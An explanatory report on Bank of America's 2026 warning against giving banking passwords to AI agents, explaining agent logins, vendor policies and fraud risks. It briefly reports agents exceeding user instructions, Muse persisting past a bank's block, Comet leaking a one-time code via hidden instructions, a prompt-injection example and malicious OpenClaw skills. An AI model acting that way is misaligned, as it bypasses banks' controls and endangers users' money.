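# Bank of America's October 2026 warning against giving banking passwords to AI assistants

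## What did Bank of America tell its customers?

In late October 2026, Bank of America emailed customers to ask them not to share their online banking username and password with outside services, including AI agents. It told them that anyone who did so was responsible for what followed. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as operating a website. Several technology companies were by then offering agents to the public, and some bank customers had given an agent their banking login so that it could manage an account for them.

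### The email

Bank of America sent customers an email titled "Protecting your finances in the AI World", which Keverenge (2026) described in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* on the technology site Android Authority. The bank cautioned customers against giving a username or password to outside services, specifically mentioning agents that offer to act on a customer's behalf. It added that if customers did so anyway, "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access".

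That phrase is broad enough to cover both a payment the customer asked for and one the agent got wrong. On a plain reading, it might even cover a payment by a thief who stole the password from the agent's maker. As Keverenge pointed out, the warning does not override federal protections for transfers that really are unauthorised, though a worried customer could take it to mean that the bank would refund nothing.

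The wording became public when Bryan Toporek posted the email on Bluesky, a social network. A Bank of America spokesperson then confirmed to TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the email was genuine, and TechCrunch published its report on 27 October. The confirmation was useful because an unexpected message about passwords in a bank's name is also the standard form of phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank to collect people's logins.

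Keverenge described no customer who had lost money through an agent, at Bank of America or anywhere else. The article's evidence of a current problem came from the news site Axios, whose reporters had learned that major US banks were finding unapproved agents in customers' accounts and that some of these agents went beyond their users' instructions. The email is therefore best read as a warning about a risk and advance notice of the position the bank would take if something went wrong, and it is poor evidence that losses had already happened.

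In the same message, the bank praised its own investments in AI, saying they had made banking easier, more personalised and more secure. Keverenge found it curious that the bank combined this praise with the warning. In April, *AI gives Bank of America 'places to go we haven't gone'* (Donoghue, 2026) reported that Erica, the bank's virtual assistant, had passed 21 million active users, and that the bank planned to put more AI, including agents, into the services its customers use. According to American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*, chief executive Brian Moynihan told the Forbes Iconoclast Summit that the bank had spent around $250 million on new AI deployments so far that year. Moynihan also said that Erica came about after the bank's technologists tried putting Google search inside the mobile app, where a customer who asked for a balance might get a picture of a scale.

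Bank of America can promote Erica and warn against outside agents without contradicting itself, because customers who use Erica don't give their passwords to another company. But the bank does have an interest in the matter, since it intends to offer products that overlap with the ones it warned about.

### Credentials, agents and aggregators

Credentials are the username, password and any one-time code that someone needs to log in to an account. Under Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026), the bank links all of a customer's eligible accounts, including joint accounts, when the customer first sets up an online ID, so one set of credentials can give access to several accounts. Someone who has logged in can move up to $9,999,999.99 between the customer's own checking and savings accounts. The standard limit for sending money to another Bank of America customer by account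 number is $3,500 a day and $10,000 a week. Nobody can edit or cancel an immediate one-time transfer once it is submitted.

A one-time code is a short-lived number that the bank sends to the customer, often by text message, as a second proof of identity at login or payment. It adds protection only as long as the customer keeps it private. A customer who gives an agent the code as well as the password has given it both proofs of identity. Bank of America customers who add a feature called Secured Transfer, and receive a one-time passcode on their mobile device, may also qualify for higher limits when they send money to someone else.

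An AI agent can open a bank's website, fill in the form and press the button to pay a bill, whereas an ordinary chatbot can only explain how. A third-party agent comes from a company other than the bank, and the bank has not vetted it. Madison Mills, an Axios reporter interviewed for CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, said that in many cases customers were giving such an agent their username or password, against their bank's terms of service.

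A data aggregator is a company, such as Plaid, that collects customers' bank data and passes it to the apps those customers use. Someone who connects a checking account to a budgeting app may be relying on an aggregator they have never heard of. Aggregators were getting data out of bank accounts for years before AI agents arrived, and the bank wrote its older advice with such services in mind.

By autumn 2026 customers had several agents to choose from. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) linked the growing popularity of agents like Muse to banks' decisions to rewrite their terms of service. Keverenge also named Google's Gemini and Claude Duet, which can manage tasks across connected apps, as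 well as OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, for complex tasks across apps and files, and OpenAI's Dots, which keeps working while its user is away.

There is direct evidence that people let Muse into their accounts, beyond the fact that a company sells it. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking the agent dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). PYMNTS also found that 37% of AI "power users" already treated AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking. The share among ordinary customers is presumably smaller, and managing finances with AI does not have to involve giving it a password.

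OpenAI, for example, was offering to link ChatGPT to its users' bank accounts. In NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, Assistant Professor Rosanna Bellini warned that such links let ChatGPT build revealing profiles of people, and that linking a joint or custodial account can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. Giving an AI assistant a Bank of America login raises the same concern more strongly, because the bank puts joint accounts under the same online ID by default.

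### The bank's older advice

Bank of America was already discouraging customers from sharing their logins before October. In *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing*, a help page online by June 2026, the bank explained that a third party with a customer's login has the same access to information as the customer. The customer usually cannot limit what the third party sees. The third party also stores the login, so a security breach at that company could expose it. The company could also keep viewing the account after the customer had stopped using its service.

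On the same page, the bank offered an alternative for services that support it. The customer logs in directly at Bank of America and consents to share data, so the outside company never needs the password. Customers can see which services are connected this way and revoke access for any of them. For services that still had a customer's password, Bank of America said the safest way to cut them off was to change the password, and warned that a company might keep the data it had already collected.

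Bank of America had already asked customers to keep their passwords private. In October it added a mention of AI and a sentence on responsibility. The bank had written the June page about "apps and websites" and had not mentioned agents. In the older advice, it had said that sharing account information "should be carefully considered", but not who would pay for a mistake.

Both changes reflect a shift in the bank's concerns. The June page is almost entirely about who sees, stores or might leak information, which suits a budgeting app that reads transactions and draws charts. In October the bank wrote about "activity", and an agent with a full login can act in an account as well as view it. The older advice already implied this, since a password that lets a company read everything usually lets it make payments too, but the bank had not said so explicitly.

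The bank also changed how it delivered the message. It sent the email to customers unprompted, whereas they had to look for the help page themselves and would probably do so only after wondering whether an app was safe.

### From the CNBC interview to the email

Moynihan had been speaking about the dangers of AI for some weeks by then. On 14 September, *BofA and PNC respond to rising AI fears* (Place, 2026) reported that he and Mark Wiedman, president of the large US bank PNC, had acknowledged public alarm over AI's rapid advance and said their banks were working to control the risks.

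A month later, the bank spoke specifically about agents. Albu reported that Bank of America indicated in a CNBC interview on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it developed protocols to establish who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI authorises. The speaker was evidently Moynihan, because *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, attributed matching remarks to him from an interview that same week. Moynihan said the bank felt strongly that a human should be involved, and should give authorisation, before money leaves an account. He wanted to avoid a customer telling the bank that an agent had moved their money and that they did not know why or where it had gone.

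Albu added that the bank was working with the companies that supply agents to prevent such cases, and PYMNTS reported that the bank was writing liability rules with agent developers. Moynihan presented the limits as lasting until the bank had worked out the rules. Citigroup took a firmer line, saying that it does not allow third-party agents to log in to customer accounts. PYMNTS counted Bank of America among four large financial firms that had declared within a week that outside agents could not move customers' money, although authorised connections could still read balances.

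The difference between reading account information and moving money partly explains the email. A password allows both, so a bank cannot use it to permit one and refuse the other. If a customer gives an AI agent full credentials, the bank has to detect the agent and stop it when it tries to make a payment. It is simpler to ask customers not to share their credentials.

The bank's statements about liability are harder to reconcile. In mid-October the chief executive described the question of who pays as unsettled, but within two weeks the bank was telling customers that they were responsible. The statements are consistent if the email describes the bank's position only until it reaches an arrangement with the agent developers. Such an arrangement might move part of the cost to the developers, or it might only settle how the companies divide the costs that customers don't bear. Neither Albu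 nor PYMNTS reported any terms.

A new version of the bank's online banking terms took effect on 19 October, between the interview and the news of the email. A copy of Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026) from 30 August already carried the October date, so the bank had prepared this version before Meta launched Muse and well before Moynihan spoke to CNBC. This suggests that the bank did not plan the terms, the interview and the email as one campaign. Under the new terms, customers who use the online services, or authorise others to use them on their behalf, agree to be bound by the whole agreement.

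The agreement opens with a notice in capitals that it contains an arbitration clause and a class action waiver. Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and the waiver stops customers from suing as a group. Both would matter to a customer disputing an agent's payment, but neither was a response to AI agents in October. The arbitration clause took effect on 18 May, in an earlier revision. NCLC's *Bank of America Adoption of Forced Arbitration Provisions* (2026), a letter to Moynihan from a group of public interest organisations, condemned the change, objecting that it would block customers' access to the courts and end their right to a jury trial.

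The 19 October version was still on Bank of America's website on 27 November, a month after the email became public. Another large bank, Wells Fargo, went further in its written terms. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) listed third-party AI tools by name among the key changes to terms that took effect on 24 November.

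## How do apps and AI agents log in with a customer's password?

Outside companies had been logging in to bank accounts with customers' passwords for roughly 25 years before AI agents began to do it. They used login scraping, also called screen scraping, in which software signs in with the customer's credentials and reads the pages the bank built for the customer. An agent can log in with the same password, but it does different things once inside the account.

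### Login scraping

A customer who wanted a budgeting app to show a bank balance typed the bank username and password into the app. The app usually passed them to a data aggregator, which kept a copy. Merrill's *Top FAQs about sharing your account information with third parties*, a help page from Bank of America's brokerage, describes customers giving their credentials directly to aggregators, which store them and use them to fetch account data. At intervals, without the customer present, the aggregator's software opened the bank's login page, entered the stored credentials, and copied the balance and transactions from the places its programmers had specified. The aggregator then sent the figures to the app.

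A script like this finds the balance only because a programmer has told it where to look on the page. If the bank moves the balance, the script can fail until someone rewrites it. Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* reported that the US had nearly 11,000 banks and credit unions, and that many start-ups couldn't afford to build and maintain the tools for all of them. They relied instead on aggregators, each of which might serve thousands of apps.

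According to American Banker's *Is it time to end screen scraping*, aggregators logged in with the customer's permission whether or not the bank supported the technique. Each service stored its own copy of the credentials, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Aggregators*, so someone with three money apps might have a bank password stored in three companies' systems. Logging in also took time and computing resources, so services did it less often, and the balance customers saw was often out of date.

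### From throttling to bank-authorised connections

Yodlee, one of the first aggregators, started in 1999. Mint, the budgeting app that made the practice familiar to ordinary customers, launched in 2007. American Banker reported that Yodlee came to work with more than 300 banks as well as with start-ups, so not all banks were hostile to aggregators.

On 5 November 2015 Business Insider, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that some of the largest banks were restricting the data that reached Mint. Wells Fargo had added a security step the month before, and aggregators could no longer retrieve its customers' data automatically. JPMorgan said in PYMNTS's *Banks Battle Aggregators For Customer Data* that Mint's requests were flooding its systems at a busy time. That is plausible, since banks also told Financial Advisor that scraping often made up more than half the traffic on their websites.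 Some apps responded by masking their IP addresses, which identify computers on the internet, to make themselves harder to block.

Banks also worried about theft in 2015. No aggregator had been hacked by then, PYMNTS noted, but it was unclear whether a bank would still protect customers who had voluntarily given their credentials to one that was later hacked. Bank of America gave its own answer to almost the same question about AI agents in its October 2026 email.

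In 2021 Plaid agreed to pay $58 million to settle a privacy class action brought by customers. They alleged that Plaid had collected more of their banking data than their apps needed and had obtained their logins through screens made to look like their banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

Banks and aggregators were meanwhile moving to bank-authorised connections, the password-free kind that Bank of America recommended on its June help page. Finextra's *Bank of America preps data sharing service* described a pilot with two aggregators in which a token replaced usernames and passwords. Chase, Wells Fargo and Capital One already had similar deals. Wells Fargo signed its 17th such agreement, with Yodlee, about four years after it began. Financial Planning's *Wells Fargo signs deal with Envestnet Yodlee* reported that the agreement covered Yodlee's 1,400 clients and that the bank believed it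 had nearly eliminated the threat from scraping.

The amount of login scraping that remains is hard to estimate because published figures count the connections that replace it, not the accounts that aggregators still open with a password. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX, 2026), a non-profit that writes technical standards for sharing financial data in the US and Canada, said in April that more than 114 million customer accounts were connected through links that follow its standards. JPMorgan Chase's *Open banking should be built on trust* reports that 25 million customers share data with more than 20,000 apps. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024) called credential-based scraping "prevalent in the market" in its November 2024 rule on data access. Since then, the brokerages Fidelity and Charles Schwab have restricted it, and according to eMarketer's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan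 continue the data access crackdown*, agreements with aggregators have made sharing credentials unnecessary "in many cases". Scraping has probably become uncommon at the biggest banks and lasted longer at small ones, which have less money to build connections.

### What an agent does differently

By 2026, large banks had spent a decade persuading app companies to stop using customers' passwords. AI agents brought the practice back using different software. FDX's recap of a July 2026 webinar on agents lists "agent-powered scraping using credentials" as the opposite of governed access, and covers the difference between reading data and taking actions as a separate topic.

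Budgeting apps held passwords that would usually have let them pay bills, but their programmers wrote scrapers, which follow fixed scripts and only collect data. With an AI agent, the user states an aim and the AI model works out the steps as it goes along, which can include making payments.

An AI agent operates a website by looking at the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product that OpenAI has since retired, explains that the agent took screenshots of its browser window, used them to choose what to do, and adjusted when it ran into difficulty. In outline, the agent's software sends the model a picture of the page, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model returns one action, such as clicking a button or typing some text. The software carries out the action, takes another picture and repeats the cycle until the model indicates that the task is finished.

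This makes an agent much less likely than a scraper to break when the bank redesigns its payment page, because the model can look for the button in its new place. But the model can also misread the page. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns users that the agent might click the wrong button, complete a purchase without permission, or confirm that it has finished a task when it hasn't.

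An AI agent may keep trying to reach a bank's login page after the bank blocks it. In *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*, Koh and Chee (2026) described a test in which their Singapore newspaper, The Straits Times, told Muse to get into a customer's account at OCBC, a bank that had blocked such agents. Muse first landed on a page that denied it access. It kept trying, without further prompting, until it reached the login page, and then asked the user to enter her credentials. A simple scraper would more likely have returned an error. This was a single trial, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

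### Where the password is

The most obvious way to give an agent a password is to type it into the chat, but this is also the worst way, because the model reads the password and the provider may store it with the rest of the chat. Under the rules for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI kept chats until the user deleted them, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* now advises users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation.

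Secrets such as passwords might also end up in an assistant's memory. Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once, according to Meta's launch announcement (2026). Meta says that credentials, including passwords a person types into the browser, go into separate secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

A password manager, a program that stores logins and fills them in, keeps the password out of the chat. Google says its Password Manager can, with the user's permission, sign Gemini in to a website without sharing the password with Gemini. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a similar arrangement in which 1Password, another password manager, fills in the login, and the password never enters the material Claude works from. Meta promised at Muse's launch to support 1Password soon.

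All of these methods make it harder for the model to leak a password, because the model never has it, but they don't limit what the agent can do after the password manager has signed it in. A customer who hears that an agent "can't see" the password might easily think the account is better protected than it is.

The agent may not need a password if the customer has already logged in. A website recognises a signed-in visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data that it stores in the browser, and software working in the same browser can use the cookie too. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* mentions a Chrome extension that can work in a session the user has already opened. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reported in July that Google's Gemini Spark could also use accounts where the user was already signed in, once the user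 allowed it. In its warning, Bank of America asked customers not to give out their username and password, but a customer who lets an agent work in an open banking tab has, strictly speaking, given out neither.

### Where the browser runs, and who supplies the code

Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome work in the browser on the customer's computer. ChatGPT's cloud browser and Muse run on remote computers that their providers operate, so they can continue a task after the customer closes the laptop.

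A remote browser keeps the signed-in session on the provider's computers. Users of ChatGPT's cloud browser type their credentials into a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that it does not store the credentials and that the model has no access to them. But the session stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Muse's remote machine stores the credentials as well as the session. Meta plans a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta could technically access the current one.

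When an AI agent uses a browser on the customer's own device, the browser session stays on that device, but the contents of the bank's pages still leave it. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and Anthropic warns that anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. On a bank's website, that would normally include names, balances and recent payments. Sessions in Claude's side panel are also saved in the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices.

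A one-time code can reach the agent's browser in several ways. With ChatGPT's cloud browser, the customer types the code in during sign-in. 1Password can handle both passwords and one-time codes for Claude, so a customer who keeps both there may not have to type anything. If the bank sends codes by email, an agent that can read the inbox can probably read the code. OpenAI used a similar case to explain prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page misleads an agent. In its example, the text tells the agent to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail.

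### An example: "pay my electricity bill"

Suppose a customer gives this instruction to ChatGPT's cloud browser, and the bank does not block it. The bank and the bill are invented, but the agent's actions follow the process OpenAI describes.

1. ChatGPT chooses a route. The customer has not named a website, so the model could pay on the electricity company's site or through the bank's bill payment page. It also chooses whether to use the browser or a connected app. Say it settles on the bank.

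2. It looks for the amount, perhaps in the customer's connected email account. If it finds both a bill and a later reminder with a different total, it has to choose between them.

3. It asks the customer for permission to open the bank's website. A customer who has switched to automatic approval has handed over this decision too, and ChatGPT then asks only if the address seems unsafe. Before the login form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing.

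4. The customer types the username and password into the secure form. For as long as the login takes, both are on a computer that the customer does not control.

5. The bank texts a one-time code, and the customer types that in as well. The remote browser has now received both proofs of identity.

6. The bank accepts the login and leaves a cookie in the remote browser. This is the secret that stays with the provider. Banks tend to end idle sessions quickly, so it may not be useful for long, but while it works it replaces the password and the code together.

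7. The model reads the account page and fills in the payment. It chooses which account the money comes from, which saved payee receives it, the amount and the date. Any of these could be wrong in a way that looks perfectly normal on the screen, for instance if the payee is the supplier at the customer's previous address, or if the money comes out of a joint account.

8. ChatGPT asks the customer to confirm the payment in the chat. The decision is back with the customer here, although the customer may be approving ChatGPT's description of the payment without having seen the bank's page. Anyone who wants to check can take over the browser and look.

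9. The customer agrees, and the model presses the button. If the customer thinks of another errand while the session is still open, ChatGPT can start on it without a new login.

The customer was asked for something only at steps 3, 4, 5 and 8. Older aggregators took the password once and kept it indefinitely, so OpenAI's arrangement handles the password better. But the aggregators' software made almost no decisions, whereas here the model made most of the choices that determined where the money went. The customer therefore has to catch every earlier mistake when confirming at step 8, despite having used an agent to avoid dealing with the bill.

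### What the agent makers tell users about banks

Given the same instruction, Claude should instead stop before step 9, if it gets that far. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it appeared online at the end of August, prohibits Claude from making purchases or financial transactions, whatever permissions the user has given. The four companies' rules compare as follows.

| Agent | Signing in | Bank websites | Payments |
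|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT cloud browser | The user types the password and any code into a secure form | No stated block on banks; by default, ChatGPT asks before opening any new site | ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat |
| Anthropic: Claude in Chrome | 1Password can fill in the login | Claude asks before opening financial sites | The August guide prohibits them |
| Google: Gemini in Chrome | Google Password Manager can fill in the login, with permission | Gemini aims to ask before opening sites with highly sensitive financial data | Gemini may ask the user to take over and finish |
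| Meta: Muse | Muse uses credentials from secure storage | No bank-specific rule in the launch announcement | Muse asks before making a purchase |

Anthropic is the most cautious of the four, but its help pages contradict one another. On its safety page, as it stood at the end of November, Anthropic says that Claude asks for permission before opening financial sites, but its troubleshooting page still lists banking among the categories that Claude blocks by default. The safety page also prohibits stock trading and "inputting sensitive data", while the permissions guide allows Claude to enter sensitive information if the user explicitly agrees. Most likely, Anthropic relaxed a block and did not update every page. Anthropic strongly advises customers against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, and recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking.

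OpenAI changed its rules for the cloud browser within a few months. In July, when the browser was new, OpenAI said it worked only on public pages. It did not accept credentials, use password managers or complete payments, and it stopped the task if a site required a login. By late November, about a month after Bank of America's email, OpenAI had added the secure sign-in form. One request it gave as an example was to sign in to a utility account and compare plans.

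OpenAI is stricter in its Atlas browser, where the agent pauses on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. For the cloud browser, OpenAI leaves the final decision about access to each website's owner, so a bank that doesn't want ChatGPT in its customers' accounts has to block it.

Google's position is less clear, because it describes many of its safeguards as things Gemini "may" do or "aims to" do. Google's *The new era of browsing* promoted the feature partly as a way to check that bills are paid. The help page suggests "online finance chores like fetching receipts", a much more modest task than paying from a bank account. Google tells users to be especially watchful when Gemini has signed in to a site with financial information, and says they are responsible for what it does, including mistakes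 and unexpected purchases. Anthropic likewise holds users responsible for any financial transactions Claude makes for them, and for respecting websites' restrictions on automated access. A customer whose agent makes a bad payment may therefore find that both the bank and the agent's maker have disclaimed responsibility in advance.

Meta put a second program, called Sentinel, on the same remote machine as Muse. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel allows it, and Sentinel prompts the user for permission when necessary. Meta's announcement lists email and purchases as actions that require the user's approval. It doesn't mention bank transfers or bill payments, which may well require approval too.

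People who only want advice about their money can use Muse without giving it a bank password. Its finance features connect to accounts through Plaid, which passes on balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information, according to *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026), published on the day of the launch. But Muse can also open a browser and fill in forms. When the Singapore reporter asked it to get into a bank account, it went to the login page and asked for her credentials.

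## Why do banks treat a shared password as a fraud risk?

Even if an agent carries out every instruction correctly, giving it a customer's login worries the bank because it creates a second copy outside the customer's control, which a thief could use without the agent. Сизов (2026), in *Bank of America*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the email, described the worst outcome as a security flaw in an assistant that leaks the login to criminals.

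### A password opens everything

A customer might want an agent to check each morning whether their wages have arrived. The agent needs only the balance of one account, but the password gives it access to everything under the online ID, and the customer can't limit the password to that task.

Security specialists prefer to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) recommends it to companies that want to limit the damage from ransomware, software that locks up a computer until the victim pays. The same reasoning applies to bank accounts. Some thefts will succeed despite every precaution, so it helps to limit the damage each one can do. If a thief steals a key that can only read one balance, the customer loses some privacy, but a thief with the full login can try to take the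 money.

An AI agent that has the password can also change it, though paying an electricity bill doesn't require that. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), a public warning about criminals who pose as bank staff, describes thieves who log in and change the password, which locks the owner out.

### One more place to steal it from

Customers can already lose a password to phishing or malware, and sharing it with an outside company gives thieves another place to steal it. Gary McAlum, chief security officer at the financial company USAA, argued in American Banker's *Data aggregators push back against notion they have a fraud problem* that each additional party compounds the risk. A criminal who breaks into a company that stores logins may also get all of them, rather than the single login gained by deceiving one customer.

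Makers of AI apps have already exposed data from millions of users. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), a security researcher reported reaching 300 million messages from over 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI through an exposed database. The app is a "wrapper" that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its users had to trust the app's maker as well as the company whose model they chose. The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), a machine-written summary, instead reports 406 million records and 18 million users for the same app. It adds that the security group CovertLabs found 196 of 198 iPhone apps, most of them AI apps, leaking user data. Those 198 apps may not be typical of the rest.

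Neither account mentions bank logins, but the leaked chat histories would have included any bank password a user had typed into the chat.

### Leaks through add-ons

The best-documented thefts of passwords through an AI assistant involve OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* describes it as an open-source assistant that runs on the user's device and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Users extend it with "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that strangers can publish in a shared repository. The research paper *ClawdPwned* reported that some users had connected OpenClaw to their financial accounts, and warned that a malicious skill could steal credit card numbers and account credentials.

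Criminals were quick to publish such skills. Paubox's *malicious crypto skills compromise openclaw ai assistant users* reported that the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 in the first three days of February 2026, most of them posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. Skills from one uploader had nearly 7,000 downloads. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, the skill's documentation told the user to install "AuthTool", a supposedly required companion program, which then installed malware that looked for secrets such as passwords saved in the browser. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, identified one such program as a variant of Atomic Stealer, which also takes browser cookies. A thief with a cookie from an open banking session might be able to get in without the password or a new code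 until the session ends.

These cases support the banks' general worry more than the specific advice in Bank of America's email. The malware took whatever the browser had saved, so someone who installed the fake tool could have lost a bank password they had never given to OpenClaw. The thieves also seem to have been mainly after cryptocurrency, and some users may have downloaded the malware without installing it.

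In at least one reported case, the AI browser Comet also gave away a user's one-time code after following hidden instructions, according to the OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026), another machine-written summary.

None of these reports traces a loss at a bank to the leak it describes. This offers limited reassurance, because someone whose account has been emptied usually can't tell where the thief got the password.

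### Forgotten logins and bad habits

Deleting an assistant's app from a phone doesn't necessarily delete the login from the company's computers, so the company may still be able to use it. On its older help page, Bank of America advised customers to find out whether a company sells their information and what happens to their data if the company goes out of business. Few people are likely to keep track of what happens to a company whose assistant they tried for a week.

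Changing the password solves this, and Merrill suggests setting an alert as a reminder to do so regularly. But a new password cuts off every service that was using the old one, including those the customer still wants. Someone with several such services has a good reason to delay the change, and copies of the old password keep working until then.

Banks also have to consider which requests their customers get used to. The FBI tells people that companies generally don't contact them to ask for a username, password or one-time code. The advice works because customers can simply assume that anyone who asks is probably a criminal. Once a genuine assistant asks for the same three things, customers have to judge whether the request on a given page is real.

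Criminals could fake an assistant's login page in the ways they already fake a bank's. The FBI describes criminals buying search advertisements that imitate a real company's, so that people looking for their bank land on a copy of its website. The fake AuthTool exploited similar trust, since its victims expected to install something. Bank of America's *Multi-step scams* tells customers not to download software for, or give remote access to, anyone they don't know. A customer who has let an unfamiliar company's agent operate a browser has already made one exception. It's reasonable to guess that such a customer will make another more easily, but confirming this would require comparing people who use agents with people who don't.

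### From a leak to an emptied account

If a small company sells an assistant and stores its users' bank logins, an intruder who copies the database could use the logins or sell them. Encrypting the logins and keeping the key elsewhere may prevent this. Money Laundering News' *Remarks Focus on Account Takeovers, BEC Schemes, Beneficial Ownership, Technological Innovation* (2019) lists hacking, deception and purchases on hidden online forums as the common ways criminals acquire credentials.

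The buyer types one customer's username and password into the bank's real website. The bank hasn't seen the buyer's computer before, so it may well text a one-time code to the customer's phone. That code is the main obstacle for a thief who has only the password, because any code the customer once gave to the assistant has long expired.

To get the code, the thief phones the customer, claims to be from the bank's fraud department, and persuades the customer to read it out to stop a supposed fraud. In some of the FBI's cases, the caller said that someone had used the victim's details to buy firearms, then passed the victim to a second criminal posing as a police officer. A thief with the stolen database can be more convincing than most because he knows the customer's username and which assistant the customer uses.

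Once logged in, the thief changes the password and moves the customer's savings into one account. The FBI found that criminals then quickly wire the money to accounts they control, many of them linked to cryptocurrency wallets, where it is hard to trace and recover.

Several safeguards still apply at this stage. Daily payment limits can slow the thief down. The bank's fraud monitoring may hold an unusual payment, although an agent's routine visits could make unusual activity harder to detect. An alert may reach the customer in time if the contact details are current and the thief hasn't changed them. After the money has gone, the customer can ask the bank to recall or reverse the payment. The FBI advises doing this as soon as the fraud is discovered, because acting quickly may reduce or eliminate the loss. The law determines whether the bank must refund any money it can't recover.

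The harm may spread beyond one account. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026) found that 18% of people who had suffered one identity crime had experienced account takeover, compared with 51% of those with two incidents and 68% of those with three. Some rise is expected, because each additional incident is another chance for a takeover. But if each incident carried an independent 18% chance, the shares would be only about 33% and 45%. Either one theft tends to lead to another, as the centre believes, or some people are much easier targets than others. The FBI advises victims to change the password on every other site where they used it.

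### How common is account takeover?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million. That was under 2% of the $20.9 billion in losses people reported to the centre that year, but the average loss was about $76,500 per complaint, compared with $20,699 across all types of crime.

The complaint count is less exact than it looks. In its November 2025 warning, the FBI said it had already received more than 5,100 complaints since January, with losses above $262 million. It may have reclassified some complaints before publishing the annual figure. Both counts cover payroll and health savings accounts as well as bank accounts, at least under the warning's definition of the crime.

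Most victims probably never complain to the FBI. The research firm Javelin's *2026 Identity Fraud Study* put the number of account takeover victims at about 6 million in 2025, up 18% from 5.1 million the year before. That figure is broader because it includes takeovers of card accounts, but this can't fully explain why it is more than a thousand times the number of FBI complaints.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, publishes figures on business impersonation, a related crime. Consumers reported losing nearly $1 billion to it in 2025, and the highest losses involved fake banks, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. In some of the costliest scams, the victims moved the money themselves. That isn't account takeover, but both crimes may begin with an identical phone call.

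None of these figures shows losses from AI agents or from logins that customers had shared with an outside service. The FBI counted 22,364 "AI related" complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but its discussion concerns criminals who use AI to clone voices or write convincing messages. Its list of crime types has no entry for a login leaked by an app, and its list of details to include in an account takeover complaint doesn't mention which services had the victim's password. The official figures therefore can't show whether these cases account for none of the losses or a substantial share.

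The FBI attributes most account takeovers to deception by phone, text or email, or to fraudulent websites. Of the banks' arguments against sharing passwords, the one about habit is therefore most closely connected to losses people are already suffering, though it is the hardest to prove. A mass leak from an assistant's maker would be worse, but it is not a documented source of bank losses.

### What happened with the aggregators?

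Data aggregators held customers' bank passwords for about two decades, so skeptics can fairly ask what losses resulted. The most prominent official accusation came from Kenneth Blanco, then director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. On 24 September 2019, he said that in some cases criminals "appear to be using fintech data aggregators" to help with account takeovers and fraudulent wire transfers, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a bank trade association's publication.

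The criminals Blanco described had stolen data from sources other than aggregators. They used it to open fraudulent accounts on financial apps, then used the apps' links to banks to start payments that looked legitimate. Going through the apps made them less exposed to the banks' usual fraud checks. A thief with a stolen login could presumably use an AI agent in the same way.

FinCEN was receiving about 5,000 account takeover reports a month at the time, involving some $350 million. Money Laundering News noted that these were attempts, not losses, and that Blanco's total did not separate the cases involving aggregators. American Banker found that Blanco had cited no evidence for the accusation. Neither FinCEN nor the organisation that banks report fraud to responded to its interview requests, nor did security executives at several large banks.

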